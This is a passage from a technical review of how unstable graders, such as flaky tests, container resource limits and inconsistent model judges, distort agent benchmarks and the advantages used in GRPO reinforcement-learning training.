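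Buchanan and colleagues used language models to look for such defects, and their results are a reason to keep re-running solutions and graders. Cheaper models agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.21 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore relied on re-running the reference solution. On 34 tasks from another collection, their procedure flagged 14, and a manual review confirmed 12 of them. But it missed a quantum-circuit grader that gave inconsistent verdicts, a fault that repeated grading is designed to find.

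### Tests written by agents

Many environments contain tests that a model wrote, so it matters whether these are less stable than tests written by people. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files from coding agents' pull requests with 24,941 from people's. The study scanned the Python code for patterns that often make tests flaky, such as fixed delays, random numbers, the system clock, file access and network connections.

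The scan found an average of 0.41 such patterns per file in a random sample of the agents' files and 0.30 in the human files. The gap came from two categories:

| Pattern | Human files | Agent files (random sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers or system clock | 3.1% | 5.2% |
| File access | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Fixed delays | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Network connections | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These figures measure only the risk of flakiness, because a test the scanner flags can still be sound. A test that opens a file in its own temporary directory is stable, and a test of a timeout may need a short delay. Jhanglani and colleagues planned to run 1,000 suspicious tests from each group 100 times, but report no results from that stage. Some of the gap between the groups may also reflect how much test code each contained. The scanner recognized assertions in 16% of the agents' files and only 7% of the human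 ones, partly because it could not read a common Python style of assertion.

The study is weak evidence that agents write flakier tests, but its list of patterns is useful. Scanning generated tests for these patterns takes seconds and shows which tests to grade repeatedly first. The study also found that agents cover more kinds of edge-case input than people do, so discarding every flagged test would remove useful checks.

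### Memory, processors and time limits

A container has two memory settings: the amount the system reserves for it and the limit at which the system kills it. If the two are equal, a momentary spike is enough to end the run. The usual sign is exit code 137, which means the system killed the process, and no failed assertion in the log. Raising the kill limit without changing the reserved memory or the processors can confirm the cause.

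The number of processors can also cause a memory failure. A build tool may start one process for each processor it detects, including those the container isn't allowed to use fully. On a larger host it starts more processes and needs more memory. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier repair to a Terminal-Bench task that trains an image classifier. Limiting the number of visible processors stopped the task's parallel builds from running out of memory. If a task fails mostly on the biggest machines, too many build processes are a likely cause.

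Processor contention slows a run without stopping it. All the tests take longer, including those that pass, and tests that rely on the fixed waits described above fail. Re-grading with a smaller processor allowance and the same memory isolates the effect of contention.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) provides the best measurement of how these limits affect results. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster and found that its scores did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The cluster killed any container as soon as it exceeded the resources listed for the task, while the leaderboard's sandbox provider allowed short overruns.

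Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the listed amounts to no limit. The Claude model, the software around it and the tasks stayed the same.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Listed amounts, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the listed amounts | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
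| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to about three times the listed amounts mainly removed spurious errors. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. With even more resources, the error rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided error had become a success, that would account for less than half of the rise.

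The other source is that generous limits let the agent solve tasks in ways that tight limits rule out. In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network to data. Some models begin by installing a large set of Python data-science packages, which works with plenty of memory but crashes the container without it. Other models write the mathematics using only the standard library and succeed either way. Loosening the limit therefore makes the test easier and reduces the advantage of solutions that use few resources.

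The size of the effect depends on the tasks. When Anthropic raised the memory to five times the baseline on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the score rose by only 1.54 points. The company also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its model service responded more slowly in busy periods, but it did not measure this.

Anthropic recommends setting the reserved amount and the kill limit separately, so that scores at the two values differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the listed amount met that condition. Other environments may need a different multiple.

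Terminal-Bench adopted the method for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose settings that left the results unchanged. They gave every task the same eight-hour time limit and repaired 19 tasks that had unstable or badly specified instructions, environments or graders. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that exceed the maximum length. The calibration does not suit every model equally, as Claude Sonnet 5 still hit the time limit on some attempts. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

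Buchanan and colleagues had chosen a simpler rule for version 2.1, which repaired version 2.0. When a resource was too scarce, they raised it to at least about one and a half times what the reference solution and the grader need. They rejected tuning resources for each task because it takes repeated experiments and adds a subjective choice. Their rule is easy to apply and check, but it depends on the reference solution being typical. A policy that writes slower code than the task's author can still hit the limit, so the maintainers' later method is safer for training.

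### When the sandbox changes the attempt

Anthropic's experiment varied the resources for the whole run, so it cannot show how many verdicts changed because the grader itself ran out of memory. The same event has a different meaning depending on when it happens:

| Event | While the policy is working | While the grader is running |
|---|---|---|
| Memory kill | An installation or build stops, and the attempt leaves a different final state | Tests crash on a patch that may be correct |
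| Timeout | The attempt ends unfinished | A slow but correct patch fails |
| Model service error | The policy stops receiving replies | The judge returns no verdict |
| Changed package or web page | The policy works with different material | The tests check against different material |

Re-grading a frozen trajectory reveals only the problems in the last column. A trajectory that ended early because of a memory kill will usually fail every time, and the grader may be right to fail it. Problems in the attempt can be separated from problems in the grading by storing the final states of attempts made under tight and generous limits, then grading every state under both limits. If the same state gets different results, the difference comes from the grader. Differences between the two sets of states under the same grading limits come from the attempt, but detecting them takes many attempts because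 the policy also varies by chance.

Some evidence suggests that scarce resources mainly affect the attempt rather than its grading. When Ding and colleagues cut processor time to a fraction of the usual amount for grading alone, almost no verdicts changed. But their tasks differed from Anthropic's, and they varied processor time, not memory.

Labeling timeouts and service errors separately matters during the attempt as well as during grading. When Buchanan and colleagues tested agents, they first removed every attempt that had failed because of infrastructure problems such as interrupted model services, failed logins and crashed sandboxes. They then sorted the remaining attempts into passes, finished but wrong answers, and attempts that ran out of time. The removed attempts made up about 27% of the total. If a training system gave each of them a reward of 0, a policy that passes 60% of its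 valid attempts would appear to pass 44%.

Over half of the remaining failed attempts had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Many of these models were slow rather than incapable. At the default limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own harness than in the benchmark's basic one, and a limit up to 32 times as long closed most of the gap. The benchmark grades whatever state the agent leaves behind, even after a timeout, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed. A system that assigns 0 to every timeout without grading the result would wrongly fail those attempts.

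Terminal-Bench's version numbers now distinguish changes to the attempt from changes to the grading. A change in the first number means the task or its resources changed and agents must run again. A change in the second means only the grader changed, so stored attempts need re-grading. A change in the last number means old results remain valid, and the maintainers include pinning previously unpinned software versions in this category. But rebuilt container images alone changed some of Ding and colleagues' verdicts, so a few stored trajectories should be re-graded even after a change that looks harmless.

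### Why a model judge changes its verdict

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score z and picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If "pass" scores one point higher than "fail" when the judge writes its verdict, the judge passes the trajectory 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the share approaches 100%. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Grading the same trajectories at both temperatures with an identical prompt shows how much of a judge's instability comes from sampling.

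Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee a stable verdict, because the scores a model judge gives to possible next tokens can vary slightly between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A commercial server processes requests from many customers in one batch, and the size of the batch can change how the processor groups its sums. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the judge picks. Most judges write an explanation before the verdict, so one changed word near the beginning may change the argument and the conclusion.

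Ayyagari lists this mechanism and two others as hypotheses, since the study measured how often verdicts change but did not isolate the reason. One is that some models send each token through only a few specialized parts of the network, and the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch. The other is that the provider may use several generations of hardware. Isolating the cause requires control of the server, because a customer of a commercial service can't hold the batch fixed. One would run an open-weight judge on a single machine, first with one request at a time and then with the same requests mixed into other traffic.

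### Three studies of repeated judging

Three studies from 2026 graded the same pairs of answers repeatedly. Their headline figures look comparable but measure different things.

| | *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Ayyagari, first pilot | Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 of the study's 21 models |
| Material | 29 tasks, two answers each | 50 questions, two answers each | Pairs from MT-Bench and JudgeBench |
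| Gradings | 50 | 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Temperature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the two answers | Random each time | Fixed | Both orders |
| Main result | 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority | 6.4% of pairs of gradings disagreed, and 80% of items were unanimous | Mean test–retest reliability of 0.94 and 0.91 |

The flip rate in *The Coin Flip Judge?* is the minority rate, meaning the share of gradings that differ from the most common verdict. It can exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie. An average minority rate of 13.6% corresponds to a disagreement rate between 14% and 24%, depending on how evenly the instability is spread, and this range is the one to compare with Ayyagari's 6.4%.

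Part of the remaining difference comes from temperature. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* repeated its comparisons ten times at temperature 0, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though it was still 50% on one question. The study attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching in the service. Answer order could also explain them. The main experiment put the two answers in random order, and if the repeat runs did too, a judge that always prefers the first answer would change its choice about half the time, even with exact arithmetic.

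Norman and colleagues designed their comparison to separate these effects. They collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks, with caching switched off. Repeating a pair in the same order shows whether the judge's choice is consistent, and swapping the two answers shows whether position affects it. On MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, the median judge changed its choice on about 9% of pairs when the order changed. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct and the items are harder, the median was about 17%. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% on MT-Bench to 25% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were instead less sensitive to position on the harder items.

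Position bias makes a judge's verdicts unstable when the grader shuffles the order of the solutions. If the grader always shows the reference solution first, the bias produces a persistent error instead. Grading the same solutions several times in each order distinguishes a judge that is sensitive to position from one that is inconsistent regardless of order.

Disagreement rates also differ widely between models, even on the same platform, so one judge's rate is a poor guide to another's. Ayyagari's main study used four judges on one cloud platform. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a disagreement rate of 0.13% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a rate of 5.2%. On another, Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7%.

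### Borderline items, vague criteria and silent updates

Most of these results concern a choice between two answers, whereas a grader in training usually passes or fails a single trajectory. A forced choice makes instability look worse when the answers are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the same judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so on many questions the judges had little basis for a stable preference.

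The closeness of the two answers seems to affect a model judge's disagreement rate more than almost anything else. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared two models from the same family and had a disagreement rate of 2.9%. In the main study, it compared ten models with an old version of GPT-4, and the rate was 0.13%. The verdict format also changed between the two experiments, so closeness may not explain all of the difference.

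Scoring each answer separately is closer to pass-or-fail grading. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If scores with that spread are normally distributed and a grader passes every answer above a cutoff, an answer whose average is 1.2 points above the cutoff would fail about 2% of gradings, and one only 0.3 points above would fail about 31%. If the unstable trajectories all have average scores near the cutoff, the grader has a problem with borderline cases. If they are spread over the whole range, it is worth looking for a different cause, such as a rubric that leaves out something the judge needs.

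Missing information makes judges less consistent. Ayyagari had models answer two-turn conversations and showed the judge each turn in isolation. Some second turns, such as a request to revise the previous answer, make little sense without the first. When the main judge graded each turn ten times, its score changed at least once on 11.4% of first turns and 17.7% of second turns. A grader would have the same problem if its rubric referred to a specification that the judge never sees.

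Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdict even when the meaning stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tried two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with 20 gradings each. In 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, the majority verdict differed between the prompts. Splitting the rubric into separate yes-or-no items and grading each one repeatedly helps trace a vague criterion. For the login task, "the code is of good quality" might become "the validation code appears only once" and "the function has no unused variables". The item whose verdict keeps changing is the one to rewrite. Reading the judge's explanations also helps, because a judge that applies a vague criterion often gives different reasons when it passes a trajectory than when it fails the same one.

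A provider can also change the model or the software that runs it without telling its customers. Norman and colleagues warn that this happens, but they ran all their evaluations within five weeks and did not measure its effect. Ayyagari found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average score of 8.33, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers an average of 7.64. With a cutoff of 8, an unannounced switch from 4.5 to 4.6 could turn many passes into fails. Requesting a fixed version helps only while the provider keeps it available, and one of the older models that Ayyagari planned to test disappeared from the platform during the study.

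A provider's update to the judge model shows up as a sudden shift in many verdicts on the same day, with stable grading before and after. A team can catch it by regularly regrading a few hundred stored trajectories and comparing the pass rates with earlier ones. The set should include borderline trajectories, since a small change in the judge will affect those first. If the pass rates shift while the prompt, settings and trajectories stay the same, the change came from the provider, and earlier measurements of the judge's stability no longer apply.

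## What changing verdicts do to the policy gradient

A wrong verdict affects the policy only by changing the advantages in its group. If wrong verdicts occur at random, they make the update weaker and noisier, but its direction is still correct on average as long as the grader is better than chance. If the grader misgrades some kinds of solution more often than others, training also pushes the policy towards the kinds it misgrades less often.

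### How random flips shrink the signal

Let c be the true correctness of a trajectory (1 or 0) and r the verdict. Suppose that the chance of a wrong verdict depends on c and on nothing else about the trajectory. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors random noise, in contrast to systematic errors, which also depend on the task and the response. Under random noise, a correct trajectory passes with probability 1 − FNR and an incorrect one with probability FPR. One formula covers both cases:

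E[r | c] = FPR + J · c

If the policy solves the task with probability s, the average reward is FPR + J · s. Subtracting this average gives the expected advantage before any division by the standard deviation:

E[r | c] − (FPR + J · s) = J · (c − s)

The FPR cancels because it adds the same amount to every trajectory's expected reward. A perfect grader would give an advantage of c − s, so the noise multiplies the expected advantage by J. When the policy solves the login task a quarter of the time, a perfect grader gives correct patches an advantage of +0.75 and incorrect ones −0.25. With a grader that has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, J is 0.85 and the average advantages shrink to +0.64 and −0.21.

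The expected update shrinks by the same factor and keeps its direction. Gupta and Joshi note that this is exact for variants of GRPO that subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. For those variants, the result holds even when groups are small or flips are correlated, because correlation between flips changes the spread of the advantages but not their mean.

Modest instability therefore removes little signal by itself. In the earlier example, two gradings disagreed on 4% of trajectories. If every trajectory has a minority rate of 2% and the rarer verdict is the wrong one, both error rates are 2% and J is 0.96. If instead 8% of the correct trajectories and 8% of the incorrect ones pass or fail with equal probability, both error rates are 4% and J is 0.92. The second case is also riskier, because the unstable 8% may share a trait such as a long running time, and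 then the flips are no longer random in the sense used here.

Error rates can also differ between tasks, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) allows for this in its analysis. Each task then has its own J, and training gives less weight to tasks with noisier graders. Averaging J over tasks can hide a serious fault. If 90 tasks have a J of 0.95 and ten have a J of −0.2, the average is 0.84, but training makes the policy worse at the other ten.

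### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which flips change as well. With an observed pass rate of m = FPR + J · s, the standard deviation in a large group is √(m(1 − m)). A perfect grader would give √(s(1 − s)). The gap between the expected advantages of correct and incorrect trajectories therefore shrinks by a factor of:

ρ = J · √(s(1 − s)) / √(m(1 − m))

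This factor, ρ, is also the correlation between true correctness and the verdict. With the same error rates as before, ρ is 0.85, almost exactly J, on a task that the policy solves half the time. On a task that it solves 5% of the time, false passes raise the standard deviation of the verdict from 0.22 to 0.29, and ρ is only 0.64.

But random flips also keep the standard deviation of a group's rewards away from zero, which limits the very large advantages that the few exceptions in nearly uniform groups would otherwise get. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that future algorithms could exploit this effect, but it brings no benefit with the usual fixed settings.

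### Rad and colleagues' equation of motion

Rad and colleagues turn the gap between correct and incorrect trajectories into a prediction of how fast the policy improves. They treat each response as a single choice between a right and a wrong answer, and assume small updates from freshly sampled groups. Their equation tracks the share of wrong answers. Written for the success rate s instead, it is:

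ds/dt = η · J / √(m(1 − m)) · [s(1 − s)]²

Here η is the learning rate and t is the number of updates. One factor of s(1 − s) appears because a group produces the largest update when right and wrong answers are both common. The other converts a change in the policy's log-odds into a change in probability, and that change is small when the probability is near 0 or 1.

Every other term is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction:

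- If J is above zero, s rises towards 1.
- If J is zero, the expected change is zero. The policy still drifts at random because each group is a finite sample.
- If J is below zero, s falls towards 0.

On this account, noise with a positive J changes how long training takes but not where it ends, hence the title *Rate or Fate?*. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a J of 0.5 doubles the computing needed. The rule fits their equation for tasks of medium difficulty. If FPR and FNR are both 25%, progress at a success rate of 50% is half as fast as with a perfect grader. At a success rate of 5% or 95%, it is about a quarter as fast, because the flips also increase the standard deviation.

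The last errors take especially long to remove. With any false negatives, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, so halving it takes twice as many total updates. Without false negatives, it falls in proportion to 1/t², and halving it takes only about 1.4 times as many. This is because when the grader accepts every correct answer, the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks as the policy improves, so the rare wrong answers still stand out.

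If the policy never solves a task, s starts at zero in the equation and stays there, because training can only reinforce solutions that the policy already sometimes produces. A perfect grader produces no updates from such a task, but a grader with false positives keeps producing updates that contain no information about correctness.

Rad and colleagues extend the model to several kinds of right and wrong answers. The sign of J still determines the direction, but when J is positive, the most common correct approach gradually replaces the other correct ones.

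### The cost in samples

Changing verdicts slow progress and also make the update noisier relative to its signal. The policy gradient is an average over trajectories, so its random error falls with the square root of their number. If the signal shrinks to a fraction ρ of its original size while the random error stays the same, restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio takes 1/ρ² times as many trajectories. This assumes that the gradients for correct and incorrect trajectories are about equally large before the advantages multiply them.

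With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, the cost depends strongly on the difficulty of the task:

| True success rate | Observed pass rate | Samples needed, compared with a perfect grader | Share of passes that are false | Share of fails that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 7.7 times | 85% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 2.4 times | 51% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 1.4 times | 5% | 10% |
| 95% | 85.8% | 3.6 times | 0.3% | 67% |

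The share of passes that are false is FPR · (1 − s) / m. The grader passes 90% of correct trajectories and 5% of incorrect ones. At a success rate of 5%, 1,000 trajectories include 50 correct ones, of which 45 pass, and 950 incorrect ones, of which about 48 pass. More than half the trajectories that training reinforces on this task are therefore wrong. The average update still points the right way because correct trajectories pass more often than incorrect ones, but an update from a small number of groups may easily point the other way.

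Training longer at the same learning rate recovers the lost distance sooner than the table suggests. On the 5% task, it takes about 1.6 times (1/ρ) as many updates, but the policy also accumulates more random movement. The figure of 2.4 applies when the precision must match too.

Two graders with the same J can lead to very different sample requirements. With a J of 0.85, the 5% task needs 1.2 times the samples if all the grader's errors are false negatives, and 4.5 times if they are all false positives. On a task that the policy solves 95% of the time, the two figures swap. An occasional false pass is therefore a much bigger problem than an occasional false fail on a collection of hard tasks, and the reverse is true once the policy solves most of them.

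### A group of eight with one wrong verdict

The formulas describe averages over large groups, but GRPO often works with eight or sixteen trajectories at a time. Suppose the policy has learned the login task so well that all eight patches in a group are correct. A perfect grader passes them all, so every advantage is zero. The zero is a convention, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

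Now suppose a timeout makes one of the eight patches fail. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33:

| | All eight pass | One correct patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the patch that timed out | 0 | −2.65 |
| Advantage of each other patch | 0 | +0.38 |

All eight patches are equally good, but training makes the one that timed out less likely with seven times the weight it uses to make each of the others more likely. Some training software divides by the sample standard deviation, which uses G − 1 in place of G, and the advantages are then −2.47 and +0.35.

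The large value depends only on the counts of passes and fails in the group, not on the trajectory's content or the policy's confidence. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a passing trajectory's advantage is √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁻ is the number of fails in the group and n⁺ the number of passes. A failing trajectory's advantage is −√(n⁺/n⁻), so a false fail that is the only fail in a group of sixteen gets −3.87.

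At an FNR of 5%, the chance that independent flips produce mixed verdicts in a group of eight correct trajectories is 1 − 0.95⁸ − 0.05⁸, or 34%. For a group of sixteen it is 56%. A group in which every trajectory is wrong also gets mixed verdicts when one of them receives a false pass.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all rewards are equal, but it keeps such a group if a flipped verdict makes the rewards differ. This can affect many groups because uniform rewards are common. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems from a small Qwen model and found that 65–67% of the groups had uniform rewards, depending on the answer checker. If the answers are all correct or all wrong in 650 of 1,000 groups, and the grader has an FPR and an FNR of 5% with independent flips, about 219 of those 650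 groups would appear mixed. Assuming the other 350 groups stay mixed, almost 40% of the groups the filter keeps would contain answers that don't actually differ in correctness.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse because it rescales every mixed group to an average squared advantage of 1. A group that is mixed only because one patch timed out then gets the same overall weight as a group with four correct and four incorrect patches. Subtracting only the mean would give the timed-out patch an advantage of −0.875 and the others +0.125, so the group's average squared advantage would be less than half that of the evenly split group.

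If the timeout is equally likely to hit any of the eight patches, it causes many small random changes to the policy that cancel over enough groups. When exactly one verdict flips, each patch has a 1/8 chance of an advantage of −2.65 and a 7/8 chance of +0.38, so its expected advantage is zero. In such groups, flips that don't depend on a patch's content add variance to the training but no bias.

### When flips depend on a trait of the solution

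The moves don't cancel if the timeout hits some patches more often than others. Suppose correct long solutions time out 20% of the time and correct short ones 2%, and the policy writes both kinds equally often. A perfect grader would reward both equally. The unstable grader gives long solutions an average reward of 0.80 and short ones 0.98. After subtracting the mean of 0.89, the average advantage is −0.09 for long solutions and +0.09 for short ones, or about ±0.29 after dividing by the standard deviation. Training favors short solutions in every batch, and more samples make this preference more reliable instead of averaging it out.

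Such a preference can outweigh correctness. Suppose 90% of long solutions and 75% of short ones are right, and the grader passes 80% of correct long solutions, 98% of correct short ones and no wrong ones. Long solutions then pass 72% of the time (0.90 × 0.80) and short ones 73.5% (0.75 × 0.98), so the policy gets slightly more reward for choosing the less accurate approach. J is positive for long solutions, for short ones and for the mixture, so the rule that a positive J leads to learning doesn't reveal the problem.

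Measured error rates may improve as this happens. In the first example, the grader's FNR starts at 11% and falls towards 2% as the policy abandons long solutions. The average reward rises from 0.89 towards 0.98, although the share of correct solutions doesn't change. Egashira and colleagues note that FPR and FNR stay constant during training under random noise but can change under systematic errors.

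Unstable verdicts are likely to be related to response length because several causes of instability depend on it, including time limits, memory limits and processor contention. Some training software adds another cause. The library that Rad and colleagues used gives a reward of 0 to responses cut off at the maximum length, and they warn that this adds systematic false negatives. Gupta and Joshi describe penalties for truncated responses as a form of reward noise.

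False positives can also depend on a trait, as with the judge that passes a certain style of wrong answer half the time. Suppose the policy solves a task 30% of the time, and the grader again has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%. The average reward is 0.305, so wrong answers in that style become more common because their average reward is 0.5. Correct answers average 0.9 and would eventually dominate if the policy could produce them at will, but the style can dominate instead when the task is too hard for that.

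A simple check is to take the trajectories in the re-grading log that usually pass and compare the share of failed gradings across groups with different lengths, running times or programming approaches. If long solutions fail 20% of their repeats and short ones 2%, the flips are not random, and the formulas for J and the number of samples needed describe only part of the harm. The check leaves out trajectories that always fail, so it can't detect a trait that causes a persistent false negative.

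### When one event flips the whole group

Grading jobs for the same task often run at the same time and share services, so one event can affect several verdicts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, analyze the extreme case, in which, with probability p, the grader inverts every reward in a group, and otherwise grades the group correctly.

Inverting changes each reward r to 1 − r. The standard deviation stays the same and every advantage changes sign, so with A as the list of correct advantages and A′ as the list that training uses:

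E[A′] = (1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

FPR and FNR both equal p here, so 1 − 2p equals J. This result stays exact after dividing by the standard deviation, unlike the result for random flips in general. At p = 10%, the expected advantages are 80% of the correct ones. A group of eight correct patches also causes no harm, because the inversion makes all eight fail and the advantages are still zero.

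If each verdict flips independently with the same probability, the expected reward of every trajectory is the same as before, but the groups look very different. Take a group with two correct and six incorrect patches:

| | One decision flips the whole group | Each verdict flips independently |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flip for each verdict | 10% | 10% |
| Expected advantage of a correct patch (1.73 without flips) | 1.39 | 1.35 |
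| Groups with at least one wrong verdict | 10% | 57% |
| Uniform groups that become mixed | None | 57% |

Independent and whole-group flips produce nearly the same expected advantages in this mixed group. Independent flips do harm by scrambling the order within groups and creating contrasts where there are none. Whole-group flips keep the contrast between right and wrong intact, with the correct sign nine times out of ten. Plesner and colleagues point out that equal expected rewards don't imply equal expected advantages, because each realized group is normalized by its own standard deviation.

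Their second version of shared noise is closer to a real failure. One random decision turns every pass into a fail, and another, independent of the first, turns every fail into a pass. If only one of them occurs, all eight trajectories get the same reward and the group drops out of the update. With both rates at 10%, the advantages are correct 81% of the time, zero 18% of the time and inverted 1% of the time. The expected advantage is still 80% of the correct one, but the flips add half as much variance as with a single decision.

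A database outage that lasts through the grading of a whole group has the same effect as the first decision alone, wasting the group without pushing the policy in the wrong direction. An outage that starts halfway through is worse, because correct patches pass if graded before it and fail if graded after. A team with such outages may do better to grade each group all at once than over several hours, as long as the log marks the outage failures so that they aren't mistaken for real verdicts on the task.

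In the second version, swapping FPR and FNR leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, so an experiment that injects noise this way can't show which kind of error is worse for learning correctness.

### Errors that cluster within a task

Real errors are rarely either fully independent or fully shared within a group. Xin measured how strongly answer checkers' errors cluster within groups, using the intraclass correlation. A value of 0 means that an error on one answer gives no indication of errors on the others, and 1 means that the eight verdicts in a group are either all wrong or all right. The pooled value was 0.530 (95% interval 0.500 to 0.560).

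A formula from survey statistics gives the effective size of a group of G trajectories with error correlation κ as G / (1 + (G − 1) · κ), which for eight answers is 8 / 4.71, or 1.70. Eight answers to one problem therefore provide about as much information on the checker's error rate as 1.7 answers to unrelated problems. Errors that affect the whole group alike can cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean, so this figure does not imply that the policy learns from only 1.7 answers.

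When false negatives cluster by task, fewer groups of correct trajectories get mixed verdicts but more fail completely, even if the average FNR stays the same. At an FNR of 5%, independent errors produce mixed verdicts in 34% of groups of eight correct trajectories. If errors always hit all eight together, no groups would be mixed, but 5% would fail completely. A beta distribution, a common choice for varying rates, can model an intermediate case in which the error rate varies between tasks. With an average of 5% and a correlation of 0.53, about 11% of groups are mixed and about 1% fail completely.

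The figure of 0.53 applies to persistent errors, because all four checkers in the study follow fixed rules. Answers to the same problem often share a notation, so a checker that can't parse it rejects them together. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units written out in text, but 0.69 for answers with square roots. The study doesn't show how errors from random timeouts or a judge's inconsistent verdicts would cluster.

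Part of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between problems. If the checker makes many errors on some problems and few on others, pooling the problems produces a positive correlation even when errors on the same problem are independent. Xin acknowledges this but doesn't separate the two explanations. In either case, the average error rate poorly predicts the errors in a particular group.

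Xin also recalculated the advantages with each of the four checkers' verdicts. Between the two checkers that disagreed most, at least one advantage changed sign in 0.83% of the groups. The same method would work for an unstable grader. It would involve re-grading a few hundred complete groups, calculating the advantages from each set of verdicts, and counting the groups in which the advantages differ. That count shows how much of the instability reaches the update, which the disagreement rate alone does not. It should include groups whose verdicts change from uniform to mixed. A count of sign changes would miss these, because their advantages start at zero, even if one moves to −2.65.

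### Clipping, optimizers and KL penalties

Most GRPO software clips the update, which the simple formulas leave out. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the policy produced it, and stops rewarding further movement once this ratio leaves a fixed range (0.8 to 1.28 in Plesner and colleagues' work). Rad and colleagues show that clipping makes no difference to their equation when the steps are small. With larger steps, or several updates from the same batch, opposite errors no longer cancel. Once a token's ratio has risen above 1.28, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still lowers the probability. The expected update can therefore pull the policy back towards the range even when J is zero because the grader flips whole groups half the time.

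Adam, the most widely used optimizer, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If noise only shrank every gradient by a factor of J, this division would largely undo the shrinkage. The random variation remains, so the number of samples needed is a more useful guide than J to what noise does under Adam. Plesner and colleagues caution that, because of this division, neither a smaller expected gradient nor an inverted group changes the parameters proportionally.

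Fixed penalties also break the symmetry. Plesner and colleagues give −0.25 to any response without a code block and keep that penalty unchanged when they invert the other rewards, so inverting a group that contains such a response doesn't reverse all the advantages. At a flip rate of 50%, the verdicts contain no information about correctness, but the policy can still learn to include a code block, so a rising reward is not evidence that the grader is informative.

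Many training setups include a KL penalty, a term that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model before training. The penalty still acts on groups whose advantages are all zero. In Rad and colleagues' model, it also keeps the success rate from reaching 0 or 1. The rate instead settles where the reward and the penalty balance, which is above the reference model's rate if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and below it if J is negative. A misleading grader therefore still makes the policy worse, although the penalty prevents complete collapse.

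El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed KL penalty, noise lowers the final success rate and not merely the speed, even when J is positive. The weaker signal balances the same pull at a point closer to the reference model. They also derive a correction for the shrunken signal, which belongs with the remedies. Their formula for a single task gives the success rate after each round of training:

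s_new = 1 / (1 + ((1 − s_ref) / s_ref) · exp(−J / (β · √(m(1 − m)))))

Here s_ref is the reference model's success rate, β is the strength of the penalty, and m is the observed pass rate at the previous success rate. If the reference model solves the task 20% of the time and the penalty is strong (β = 1), repeating the formula until the result stops changing gives a final success rate of about 68% with a perfect grader and 58% with a grader that has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%. At β = 0.1, both success rates are above 99.9%. The disagreement with Rad and colleagues is therefore mostly about the strength of the penalty. The formula assumes that each round finds the best possible policy for each task separately, which real training doesn't do, so it can't predict how much accuracy a particular run will lose.

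## What training runs with noisy rewards have found

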